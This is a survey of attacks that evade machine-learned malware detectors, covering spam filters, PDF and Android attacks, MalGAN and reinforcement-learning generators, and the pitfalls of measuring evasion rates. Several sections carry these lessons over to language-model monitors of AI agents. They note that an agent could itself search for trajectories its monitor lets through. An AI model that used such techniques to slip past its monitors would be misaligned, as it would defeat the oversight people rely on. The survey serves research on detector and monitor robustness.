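# Evasive malware, learned detectors, and what they suggest about monitors of AI agents

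## Learned malware detectors, their attackers, and monitors of AI agents

Malware, or malicious software, is written to harm the people whose machines run it, for example by stealing their data, spying on them or locking their files for ransom. Antivirus products long recognised malware by signature, comparing each new file with a database of fingerprints from malware that analysts had already caught. A program that nobody has collected yet has no entry in the database, as Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*. The volume of malware makes this problem worse. The security company Kaspersky counted 33.4 million unique malicious files in 2020, a figure that Li, Li and colleagues (2021) cite in discussing the turn to machine learning in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*. Most modern antivirus engines use machine learning,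 according to Aryal, Gupta and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*.

A learned detector generalises from examples, so it can recognise malware it has never seen, but it can also make errors that an attacker can look for. Researchers have studied that search for more than a decade, both to measure the weakness and to build detectors that resist it. Their results now also matter for monitors of AI agents, because these monitors are learned classifiers too. AI agents are language models that take actions on computers. Companies let them work with little supervision, and a common safeguard is a monitor, a second model that reads what the agent does and flags misbehaviour.

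### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector first turns a file *z* into a list of numbers *x*, a step called feature extraction. The set of all possible lists is the feature space. A classification function then turns *x* into a score *f*(*z*) between 0 and 1. The score can be read as the probability that the file is malicious, though Li and colleagues warn that it may need calibration first. The detector labels the file malicious if *f*(*z*) is at or above a threshold *τ*, and otherwise treats it as harmless.

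Detectors differ most in the data they use. Drebin, a detector for Android apps, checks each app against a long hand-made list of items, such as requested permissions, sensitive system calls and network addresses, and records a 1 or a 0 for each. A linear model then adds up the learned weights of the items present. MalConv, a detector for Windows programs, instead uses a neural network that learns its own features from the file's raw bytes, up to about two million of them. Both examine the file without running it. Other detectors run the program and record its behaviour, such as the instructions it executes and its changes to the system registry. An attacker can shift the score of a detector that reads the file by adding content that never runs, but this has no effect on a detector that watches behaviour.

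In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its scores fit a large set of labelled files as closely as possible. According to Ling and colleagues, researchers usually label each file by submitting it to a service such as VirusTotal, which collects results from nearly 70 antivirus engines. The results often conflict, so researchers either rely on one engine or take a vote. This procedure can mislabel files, and those mistakes affect every error rate in this literature.

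### Error rates, and why false alarms dominate

Two error rates describe how well a detector performs when nobody is attacking it. The miss rate is the share of malicious files that it passes as harmless, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. Lowering the threshold *τ* reduces the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate.

Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate measures how far a user can trust an alarm. Suppose 0.1% of a million files are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malware with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 950 of the 1,000 malicious files and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. More than half of the 1,949 alarms are false, even though most people would call the detector excellent.

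| Assumption | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Detector catches all malware | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| False alarm rate ten times lower | 950 | 100 | 90% |
| Malware ten times rarer | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

A malware detector's usefulness depends far more on its false alarm rate, relative to how rare malware is, than on whether it catches the last 5% of malware. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about systems that search computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which stem from intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson remarks that by then nobody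 will care when the alarm goes off. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, but evidence from power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false.

The evasion rate of an attack is the share of previously detected malware that the detector labels harmless after the attacker alters it. Suppose that attackers alter all the malware in the example and reach an evasion rate of 40%. Of the 950 files that the detector used to catch, 380 now get through, and the miss rate rises from 5% to 43%. The number of false alarms stays at 999, so the share of alarms that are true drops from 49% to 36%.

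An evasion rate also means little without the false alarm rate at which the researchers set the detector's threshold. A detector that flags one harmless file in ten is harder to evade than the same detector tuned to flag one in a thousand, and published experiments have used false alarm rates about that far apart.

### What the attacker knows

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a white-box attack, the worst case for the defender, the attacker has all four and can calculate which changes would lower the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the detector's answers. The attacker submits a file, notes the verdict or score, changes something and tries again, so the effort required depends partly on the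 number of queries.

A transfer attack needs few or no queries to the target detector. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, alters files to evade the substitute, and then uses them on the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. Attackers can combine the approaches, for instance by using the target's outputs to label the substitute's training data.

The term "black-box" somewhat exaggerates the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for and must have some idea of what it reads, because otherwise no change they made would have any effect.

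*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, argues that defenders should rely very little on secrecy. It invokes Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that survives a proper white-box test will also survive attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold. Li and colleagues, however, recommend keeping the defender's features secret, for example by randomising them, because they find in the malware literature that transfer attacks depend heavily on knowing those features.

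The two positions are closer than they look, because Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. A fixed feature list fails the first condition because replacing it means training a new detector, but randomised features might pass.

### From spam filters to malware

The contest between learned classifiers and people who want to fool them began in email. Biggio and Roli date the research field to 2004, when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues) described spam filtering as a game. The filter loses something with each error, and the spammer loses something with each change to a message. The spammer therefore makes changes only when the gain from getting through is greater than the loss from making them.

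The experiment used 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam. A naive Bayes filter, a simple model that adds up the evidence from each word, missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to a message, the same filter missed all 481. A second filter, which calculated what a spammer would do and corrected for it, missed 93.

The assumptions explain why that recovery looks almost too good. Each side knew the other's costs exactly, and the spammer believed that the filter did not account for the attack. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game run for many rounds, it never settled. Words that helped the spammer in one round became suspicious in the next, dropped out of use, and then became helpful again. The paper distinguishes this problem from drift, the ordinary change of data over time that makes any trained model less accurate. Methods for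 handling drift do not account for data that changes in response to the classifier.

Real spammers do not have a copy of the filter, so in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge and studied how much an attacker could learn about a classifier by querying it. In a companion study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users and counted how many "good words", words typical of legitimate email, a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. An attacker with no access to the filter needed at most 150 words. One who could send test queries needed 30 or fewer, although finding the best words took more than 60,000 queries. A search that used fewer than 5,000 queries produced a somewhat longer list.

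A filter's accuracy on untouched data and its resistance to attack are separate properties. In that study, the more accurate of the two filters had 31% fewer misses on ordinary mail but was easier to defeat by querying. An attacker needed only 9 words to defeat it, compared with 29 for the less accurate one. It relied more heavily on its most informative words, which the queries uncovered.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Under attack, the original filters blocked between 63% and 99.9% less spam than before. After retraining on attacked messages, they returned to within about 1% of normal. But the spammer in this test did not switch to new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new word lists.

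Early work on evading learned malware detectors used PDF files, a popular carrier for malicious code. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a learned PDF detector and tried to defeat it. According to Biggio and Roli, the most aggressive strategy they tried succeeded with 0.025% of malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov said they had no rigorous explanation for this robustness. They suspected that it came from the model's nonlinearity, because an attacker could hardly work backwards from a score that was not a plain weighted sum.

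That guess was wrong. The attack had been good enough for linear models but was too simple for this one. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues including Šrndić and Laskov, treated evasion as an optimisation problem in which the attacker seeks the lowest malice score within a fixed budget of changes. The tests used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, with thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The attacks only added content. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions, while nonlinear detectors withstood more before failing.

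The neural networks in the study at first seemed much more robust than the other models, because their scores hardly changed in response to small alterations and the search had no slope to follow. When the researchers also steered the search towards files that resembled known harmless ones, evasion of the networks rose sharply. Attacks developed on a substitute model, trained on only 100 files labelled by the target detector, were nearly as successful as white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the detector.

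A thousand files is a small test by later standards, and the calculations took place in feature space, which does not guarantee that the altered program would still run. Even so, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, this was the first demonstration that optimisation could defeat learned classifiers at the time of use, ahead of the better-known discovery that tiny changes to an image can fool deep networks.

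### Adaptive attacks

The 0.025% figure is accurate but supports almost no conclusion, because it describes only one attack, which did not suit the model. Researchers now ask for an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. If the defender then changes the defence, the test starts again.

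Carlini and colleagues consider a test against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility", even when the attacks were the best available, because those attacks were tuned to earlier defences. Some defences only hide the slope that an attack follows, much as the flat scores of the PDF networks did. The attack then fails, but just as many evading inputs exist as before, and an attacker who knows the slope is hidden can find them another way.

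Random testing cannot reliably find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an adversary does not sample at random and may find it directly.

### Monitors of AI agents

A monitor of an AI agent is a system, often itself a language model, that reads the record of the agent's work and flags misbehaviour. This record, called a trajectory, contains the agent's messages, its calls to tools such as a web browser or a command line, the outputs it receives and sometimes its written reasoning. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the monitor the task and the agent's solution or trajectory, and the monitor reports whether misbehaviour occurred. In one version of the test, it must also quote its evidence.

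Monitors of AI agents can be judged by the same error rates as malware detectors. Yang and colleagues measured the miss rate and false alarm rate of 22 language models on 3,010 samples, which ranged from plainly harmful answers and insecure code to solutions that exploit a loophole in the task. The models varied widely, and most showed the usual trade-off, in which those that missed less misbehaviour tended to flag more innocent work.

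Axelsson's arithmetic also applies to monitors of AI agents, and it shows why benchmark results can make them look more reliable than they are. Half of the samples in *AutoMonitor-Bench* contain misbehaviour. At that rate, 99.9% of the alarms from the detector in the worked example would be correct, but the figure would fall to 49% if only one sample in a thousand contained misbehaviour. A monitor's usefulness therefore depends as much on how often deployed agents misbehave as on its score on any test set.

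The benchmark's second limit is that Yang and colleagues took care to collect subtle misbehaviour but did not rework the bad samples to get them past the monitors under test. Their miss rates correspond to those of a malware detector on files that no attacker has altered. Measuring an evasion rate would require a search for trajectories that the monitor passes. A person directing the agent could do that search, as could the agent itself if it were capable enough and had a reason to.

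It is unclear whether the malware record predicts what monitors will face when that happens, because an agent's trajectory differs from a program file in ways that may favour either the monitor or its adversary. If the record does predict it, monitors that do well on fixed collections will lose much of their advantage once an adversary adapts to them, and many proposed repairs will fail the first time they are seriously tested. Otherwise, some identifiable feature of agents or monitors should make evasion harder than it has been for malware.

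## The requirement that altered malware still works

When Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF detectors in 2013, their calculations altered the lists of numbers that represented the files. A real attacker needs a file that runs, and it is hard to turn an altered list back into one. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Many different programs can share one list because feature extraction discards most of the program, and many lists correspond to no program at all. An attacker who has worked out the ideal list still has to find a program that produces it, or something close to it, and that does the same harm as the original.

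Images are much easier to alter, because an attacker can set any pixel to any value from 0 to 255 and still have an image. A byte has the same range, but Park and Yener (2020) point out in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that changing a single byte among a program's instructions can break the program. *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (2020) notes that a program may also run different instructions depending on its input, so an alteration has to leave the malware working for every input it might receive on a victim's machine.

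### Four constraints and their side effects

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) puts these difficulties into a general framework. The attacker applies a sequence of changes *T* to a program *z*, and the resulting program *T*(*z*) has to satisfy four constraints.

The available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. For example, an attacker may be able to add content but not remove any.

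Preserved semantics means that the altered program still does what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the framework treats them as equivalent if both pass every test in a set. If the tests are lax, almost any alteration counts as a success.

Plausibility means that a person who inspects the program would take it for a real one. This usually takes human judges to check.

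An alteration is robust to preprocessing if it survives whatever clean-up a defender runs before the detector reads the file, such as deleting code that can never run. Pierazzi and colleagues say an earlier Android attack lacks this robustness because a simple check for unused entries would undo it. *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (Bostani, 2025) also requires altered malware to survive preprocessing and keep its function.

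Meeting all four constraints changes the result of the attack. Suppose the attacker calculates that adding *δ* to the feature list *x* would get the program past the detector. To make that change real, the attacker has to add parts to the program, and those parts need other parts in order to work. The extra parts bring features of their own, which the framework calls side-effect features and writes as *η*. If *φ* stands for feature extraction, the altered program has the list

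*φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ* + *η*.

The side effects can raise or lower the malice score. The attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance, because the same addition may have different side effects in different programs.

### Why a feature-space result is an upper bound

Suppose a detector adds up points for the items in a program and flags any program with 5 or more. A malicious program has 7 points. Item C is typical of harmless software and counts for −3, so adding C alone would lower the total to 4 and the program would pass. But if every real component containing C also needs item D, which counts for +2, the altered program has 6 points and the detector still flags it. If this happened with 60 out of 100 programs, a feature-space calculation would give an evasion rate of 100%, although the attacker could get only 40 programs past the detector.

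Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a working attack on a program can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real programs impose. They also proved the reverse for cases where the attacker can produce every permitted change to the feature list by changing the program itself. That condition is roughly true of images but rarely true of software. *Phantomware* (2026) points to the extreme case, in which a detector flags every variant that still works, so no search for an evasive variant can succeed.

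The upper bound holds only if the feature-space calculation allows every change a real attacker could make and searches them thoroughly. Many studies allow only a few changes, so a real attacker who ignores that limit may exceed the bound.

### Small changes are the wrong yardstick

The limit on how much an attack may change its input comes from research on images. That research measures an attack by its distortion, the distance between the original input and the altered one, and counts only attacks below some maximum distance. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Gmail's malware filter, gives two reasons why this makes sense for images and text. First, people decide what a picture shows, so a classifier has made an error only if a person would still give the altered picture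 its old label. Second, people often see the same picture that the classifier receives, and they would notice heavy noise.

Neither reason applies to malware. Whether a file is malicious depends on what it does, and it doesn't have to look unchanged to anyone. A file with 1,000 altered bytes is as useful to the attacker as one with ten altered bytes, provided it still does its damage. Malware authors have long produced variants of the same program that look completely different.

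A distortion limit can exclude the best attacks. *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models for Windows PE Malware Detection* compared five attacks on Windows detectors, and the most effective one produced the files furthest from the originals.

Distortion, usually measured as the number of altered features, can also make a defence look better than it is. By this measure, Sec-SVM is a clear improvement on the Android detector Drebin, because it spreads its weights over more features and an attacker has to change more of them. But Pierazzi and colleagues evaded Sec-SVM as reliably as Drebin, and the altered apps were similar in size and complexity in both cases. Scano, Soi and colleagues later repaired and re-ran the attack in *DroidBreaker* (2026). It altered an average of 21 features to evade Drebin and 27 to evade Sec-SVM, but changed more than 900 components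 of the apps. The number of altered features is therefore a poor guide to how much of the program has changed.

Nasr and colleagues still count altered bytes, which is sensible because evasion gets easier as an attacker changes more of a file. The count gives a rough measure of difficulty and helps to compare defences. But the changes don't have to be small for the file to look plausible, since an analyst who inspects it has no original to compare it with. The file only has to resemble some real program.

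### Whether the altered files still ran

Much of the research on evading malware detectors never produced a running program. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning over six years. Roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those altered only the numerical features a detector reads, not the file itself. Park and Yener reviewed 11 attacks that produced working files. All 11 had high reported evasion rates, but Park and Yener could not rank them fairly because they were tested on different data and against different detectors. Aryal and colleagues conclude that most attacks still fail to preserve the malware's function. They add that researchers have few ways to check, since running every altered file in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, takes too long.

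The easiest argument that altered malware still works is that the added content never runs, so it cannot change what the program does. Pierazzi and colleagues relied mainly on this argument, but they also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator. They call the emulator run a smoke test, a check that nothing is obviously broken.

A better test compares what the program does before and after the change. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, recorded the system functions that each file called in a sandbox. All 18,000 altered files made the same calls in the same order as the originals, apart from those the attack had added. *Tarallo* (2025) used a more careful design, running each original and each altered file five times, and found that the altered files still worked in 89% of cases. Some of the remaining differences may be due to chance,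 because a program does not behave exactly the same way on every run. Comparing single runs cannot show whether a difference comes from chance or from damage to the program.

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) cites measurements in which between 40% and 80% of malware used at least one technique to avoid analysis or to stop early when run in a sandbox. If the original and the altered file both stop early, their sandbox records match, but this doesn't show that the harmful part still works.

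Scano and colleagues examined ten Android attacks from 2017 to 2023 and found that none had been tested by comparing records of what the apps did before and after alteration. For two, the only check was that the altered files could be packed into an app again. The code for the function tests had not been released for any of the ten. The team then re-tested three of the attacks on a physical phone, partly because malware can detect an emulator. The three were the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, AdvDroidZero, and ADE, for which the team used altered apps that its developers had published.

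| Attack | Passed build and installation checks | Ran without errors | Kept its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

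(For the attack with two repairs, *DroidBreaker* gives 38 in its text but 32 in its table.) After one repair, every app installed but none ran, so a test that checked only installation would have passed them all.

These figures need some caution because Scano and colleagues were presenting a rival attack. They also compared one four-minute run of each original app with one of its altered version, so chance may account for some of the differences. Pierazzi and colleagues had seen their apps start in 2019, and a newer version of Android may explain part of the conflict. The original code failed because of software faults, which an attacker can repair, so a broken attack is weak evidence about the detector's strength.

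The effect on evasion rates is still large. AdvDroidZero got 84% of its samples past Drebin, but only about 48% once Scano and colleagues allowed for broken apps. They estimated this by multiplying the evasion rate by the average share of working apps, which assumes that working apps evade as often as broken ones. Their own attack kept the behaviour of 46 out of 50 apps. By the same estimate, it evaded the tested detectors 78% to 92% of the time with at most 40 queries. Requiring altered malware to work has lowered some older evasion rates, but the detectors remain vulnerable.

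### What an evasion rate leaves out

Even when the altered files work, the evasion rate depends on which files the researchers count. Suppose a study starts with 1,000 malicious files, of which the detector catches 800. The attack software crashes on 200 of those 800 and alters the other 600. The detector misses 540 of the altered files, and 300 of those 540 still work.

| What the study counts | Calculation | Reported rate |
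|---|---|---|
| Passed files, out of those altered without a crash | 540 / 600 | 90% |
| Passed files, out of all previously detected malware | 540 / 800 | 68% |
| Passed files that work, out of all previously detected malware | 300 / 800 | 38% |
| Passed files plus those the detector missed from the start, out of all malware | 740 / 1,000 | 74% |

Pierazzi and colleagues reported a success rate of 100%, counting only malware that the detector had caught beforehand and that their software had altered without a crash. They left out the crashes because these reflected bugs in a research prototype. That is fair if the question is whether the detector can be evaded, but the figure does not show how often an attacker with this software would succeed. The rate also excludes malware that the detector missed before anyone had altered it, and the hardened detector missed more than the original. Of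 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the original, Drebin, caught 5,330 and missed 10%, while the hardened version, Sec-SVM, caught 4,108 and missed 31%.

Lowering a detector's threshold makes evasion harder but causes more false alarms. It also adds borderline malware to the detected files used to calculate the evasion rate. These files need only small changes to escape detection, so a stricter detector does not always show a lower evasion rate. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn against setting thresholds on the test data, which makes a detector look better than it would be in use. Like Axelsson, they also warn that a low false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when malware is rare, so an evasion rate measured at a 1% false alarm rate may come from a detector that few companies could use.

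Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological faults in each. The papers covered learned systems for many tasks besides malware detection. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least in part, and 73% used information in training that would not be available in practice.

Their experiment on Android malware shows how unrepresentative data can inflate a detector's results. When the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malware from Chinese stores, Drebin caught 96% of the malware. When both came from Google's store, it caught 85%, though overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. Drebin had partly learned to tell the stores apart, so an attack that exploited this would reveal more about the data than about malware detection.

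The dates of the training and test apps matter even more. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of testing detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. The common way shuffles all the apps, so a detector trains on some that are newer than those it is tested on. The realistic way trains on apps from 2014 and tests on those from the next two years. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are true and has a maximum of 1. When 10% of the apps were malware, the realistic test lowered Drebin's score from 0.91 to 0.58. It lowered the score of MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls functions, from 0.83 to 0.32. Even retraining may not keep a detector's performance steady, according to an extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024).

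Too much malware in the test set can hide a detector's poor performance. Trained on older apps, 90% of them malware, and tested on newer ones, MaMaDroid scored 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. Pendlebury and colleagues estimate that about 10% of Android apps are malicious.

Pierazzi and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on *TESSERACT*, deliberately shuffled their data instead of splitting it by date. With a split by date, they argued, they could not have told whether a file evaded the detector because of the attack or because of drift. Shuffling also makes the attacker's task harder, since the detector has trained on similar malware. But the evasion rate they measured is for a detector that drift has not weakened, unlike one that has been in use for a year.

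The choice of data can change an evasion rate more than most defences do. In tests by Scano and colleagues, AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin 84% of the time on apps from 2018 and 31% of the time on apps from 2020 to 2022, with a limit of 40 queries in both cases. Neither rate excludes apps that the alterations broke. The dates may explain only part of the gap, because Drebin's training data also differed between the two tests, and the newer collection required more antivirus engines to agree before an app counted as malware.

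## Generators trained on a detector's answers: adversarial networks and reinforcement learning

A black-box attack that starts afresh with every file discards what earlier files revealed about the detector. In 2017 researchers began to train models, called generators, that learn from the detector's answers which alterations tend to work. A trained generator can then apply what it learned to files it was not trained on.

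Most of these generators use either generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks together, or reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial, error and reward. Published evasion rates for both reach 100% or close to it. It is less clear how much of this success comes from learning, because several studies found that making the same kinds of changes at random worked almost as well.

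### MalGAN

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, come from research on images. One network, the generator *G*, turns random numbers *z* into an artificial picture. The other, the discriminator *D*, estimates the probability that a picture *x* is real. Both are trained on a single quantity, which *D* tries to raise and *G* tries to lower:

min over *G*, max over *D*: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

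E stands for an average over many examples. The sum is high when *D* gives real pictures a high probability and artificial ones a low probability. It falls when *G* produces pictures to which *D* gives a high probability.

Hu and Tan (2017) adapted this scheme to malware in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* and called the result MalGAN. Its generator has to fool a black-box detector that returns only a verdict, but a neural network learns by following the slope of a score. MalGAN therefore trains a second neural network to imitate the detector's verdicts, and uses the slope of that network's score to train the generator.

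The generator takes a program's feature list *m*, which has 160 entries. Each entry is 1 if the program calls a particular system function and 0 if it does not. The generator also takes ten random numbers *z*, so that one program can yield many variants. It outputs a new list that keeps every 1 from the original and turns some of the 0s into 1s. The attack only adds function calls because removing one could break the malware.

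In each round of training, the generator alters a batch of malware, and the target labels the altered lists along with a batch of harmless programs. The substitute *D*, whose output is now the probability that a program is malicious, adjusts its weights to reproduce those labels by minimising

*L*<sub>D</sub> = −E[log(1 − *D*(*x*))] − E[log *D*(*x*)],

where the first average runs over the programs that the target called harmless and the second over those it called malicious. The generator then adjusts its own weights to lower the substitute's score for altered malware by minimising

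*L*<sub>G</sub> = E[log *D*(*G*(*m*, *z*))].

The substitute learns from the target's verdicts, right or wrong. It has to copy the target's mistakes because the generator exploits them. Unlike the two networks in an ordinary GAN, the substitute and the generator are therefore not really opponents.

Hu and Tan tested MalGAN on 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malicious, against six kinds of detector. The detectors caught between 92% and 96% of the malware in the test set before the attack, and at most 0.2% after it. When the attacker and the defender trained on separate data, no detector caught more than 2.1%.

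Constant relabelling seems to explain much of this. Hu and Tan also tried training a substitute once and using its slope to alter each program feature by feature, a method others had developed for white-box attacks. The target, a random forest (a model that takes a vote among many decision trees), still caught 91% of the altered test programs. The altered lists had become too different from the substitute's training data for it to keep imitating the target accurately. Retraining the substitute during the attack halved detection on the training programs, to 46%, but detection on new programs stayed at 90%. MalGAN's generator succeeded on new programs as well.

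The attack takes a great many queries. Hu and Tan do not give a count, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They had about 32,000 malicious programs available for training the generator, and the attack on the random forest needed about 40 passes through the data. If the random forest labelled every altered list on every pass, it gave about 1.3 million answers.

### Retraining the detector, and what MalGAN leaves out

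Hu and Tan also retrained the random forest on MalGAN's output, as a defender would, and it then caught 100% of those altered programs. When they retrained MalGAN against the new detector, detection fell back to 0% within one pass through the data. They repeated this cycle ten times with the same result. They concluded that the defender is always behind, because collecting and labelling new malware takes far longer than retraining a generator.

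Because MalGAN's objective does not penalize additions, the generator can switch on any number of the 160 features and move to a new combination whenever the detector learns the old one. Hu and Tan did not build programs to match these combinations, so the near-total evasion is only an upper bound, as with other feature-space attacks. They also report only detection rates, which leaves it unclear how many harmless programs the retrained detector flagged.

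Another objection is that MalGAN needs the target's complete feature space, which Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues call a notable limitation in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Hu and Tan had anticipated this and argued that an attacker could discover the features by submitting test files and watching which changes affect the verdict. That might reveal what type of feature a detector uses, but it seems less likely to reveal an exact list of 160 functions, let alone the thousands of features in larger detectors.

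Later GAN designs moved closer to real programs. *MalFox* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) targeted third-party black-box detectors and trained the network to choose a combination of up to three ready-made ways of disguising a program. Pesidious, an open-source tool, combines a GAN that produces harmless-looking content with a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses how to use it. Its developers published no benchmark results, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026).

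### An agent that alters real files

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of turning a feature list back into a program, because the agent works on the program from the start. At each step *t* the agent observes a state *s*<sub>t</sub>, chooses an action *a*<sub>t</sub> and receives a reward *r*<sub>t</sub>. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

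E[Σ *γ*<sup>t</sup> *r*<sub>t</sub>],

where the discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The detector's score does not need a slope, and the detector does not even have to reveal a score.

Anderson and colleagues applied this to Windows malware. The state was a summary of the file in 2,350 numbers. Each action was one of a modest set of changes meant to leave the program's function intact, with the details chosen at random. The reward was 10 if the detector called the altered file harmless and 0 otherwise. The agent could make at most ten changes to a file before the attempt counted as a failure. Longer sequences would have made it harder to work out which change had earned the reward, and in early trials they encouraged the agent to keep repeating one change, which would be easy to recognise.

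The target was a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its threshold gave a false alarm rate of about 1% and a detection rate of about 90%. Anderson and colleagues trained four agents on different collections of malware, allowing each 50,000 changes in training. They then tested each agent on 200 files it had not seen, leaving out any that the detector already missed, and compared the results with those of random changes.

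| Malware collection | Evasion rate, trained agent | Evasion rate, random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a virus family | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, an advertising program | 19% | 18% |

Each test used at most 200 files, so one percentage point is at most two files. Across all four collections combined, the trained agents lead random selection by 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. In three of the four collections, they also tended to need slightly fewer changes.

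These rates are far below MalGAN's, and Anderson and colleagues attribute this to how little the attacker learns from each query. Rewards were also rare, since only 1.2% to 4.9% of the changes made in training led to an evasion. Most of the time, the agent learned only that it had failed. However, the agent's summary of the file appears to have used the same features as the detector, and Anderson and colleagues expected this to make the results better for the attacker than they would be in practice. This overlap weakens their contrast with MalGAN, although their method does not depend on it.

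Anderson and colleagues had assumed that every permitted change would preserve the program's function, but when they ran ten of the evasive files, only eight worked properly.

### MAB-Malware: a simpler kind of learning

Song, Li and colleagues (2020) argued in *MAB-Malware* that earlier agents faced an unnecessarily hard learning problem. An agent that plans sequences of changes has to learn the value of every action in every state, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The team found that most changes to a Windows file can be made in any order with the same result. After they removed the superfluous changes from files that evaded detection, one or two were usually enough.

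They therefore treated evasion as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and has no state to track. Each machine is a change paired with the specific content it uses, and the program records how often each has succeeded or failed. At each turn, it draws a plausible success rate for every machine from its record and plays the one with the highest draw. Machines with little history have uncertain estimates, so they sometimes get the highest draw and another trial, while machines with a long record of success get it often.

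MAB-Malware has two further features that make the feedback more informative. When a file evades the detector, it removes changes one at a time and credits only those the evasion needed. It also saves content that has worked to try on the next file. Anderson's agent shared the reward among all the changes it had made and picked content afresh each time.

Song and colleagues tested the generator with 5,000 malicious files against two research detectors: MalConv, which reads raw bytes, and EMBER, a tree-based detector that uses 2,350 features and is named after a public dataset. MAB-Malware's evasion rate, the share of previously detected files that it got past the detector, was 97.7% against MalConv and 74.4% against EMBER. GAMMA, a genetic algorithm that keeps and recombines the most promising variants of a file, reached 63.6% and 50.0% when it saw only the detectors' verdicts. Anderson's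 agent came last, and its evasion rate was almost the same with learning on or off. Song and colleagues concluded that it had learned nothing useful within the 60 attempts allowed.

Older results looked better than they were because some of the altered files were broken. Song and colleagues applied single changes to a sample of 50 malicious files and compared their behaviour in a sandbox before and after. Only 93 of the 253 files altered with the tools from Anderson's study (37%) behaved as before, compared with 217 of the 225 altered with Song's own versions of the changes (96%). The 37% is much lower than the eight in ten that Anderson and colleagues found, perhaps because a program can run without errors and still behave differently. MAB-Malware also checks each evasive file at the end and returns it to the queue if its behaviour has changed.

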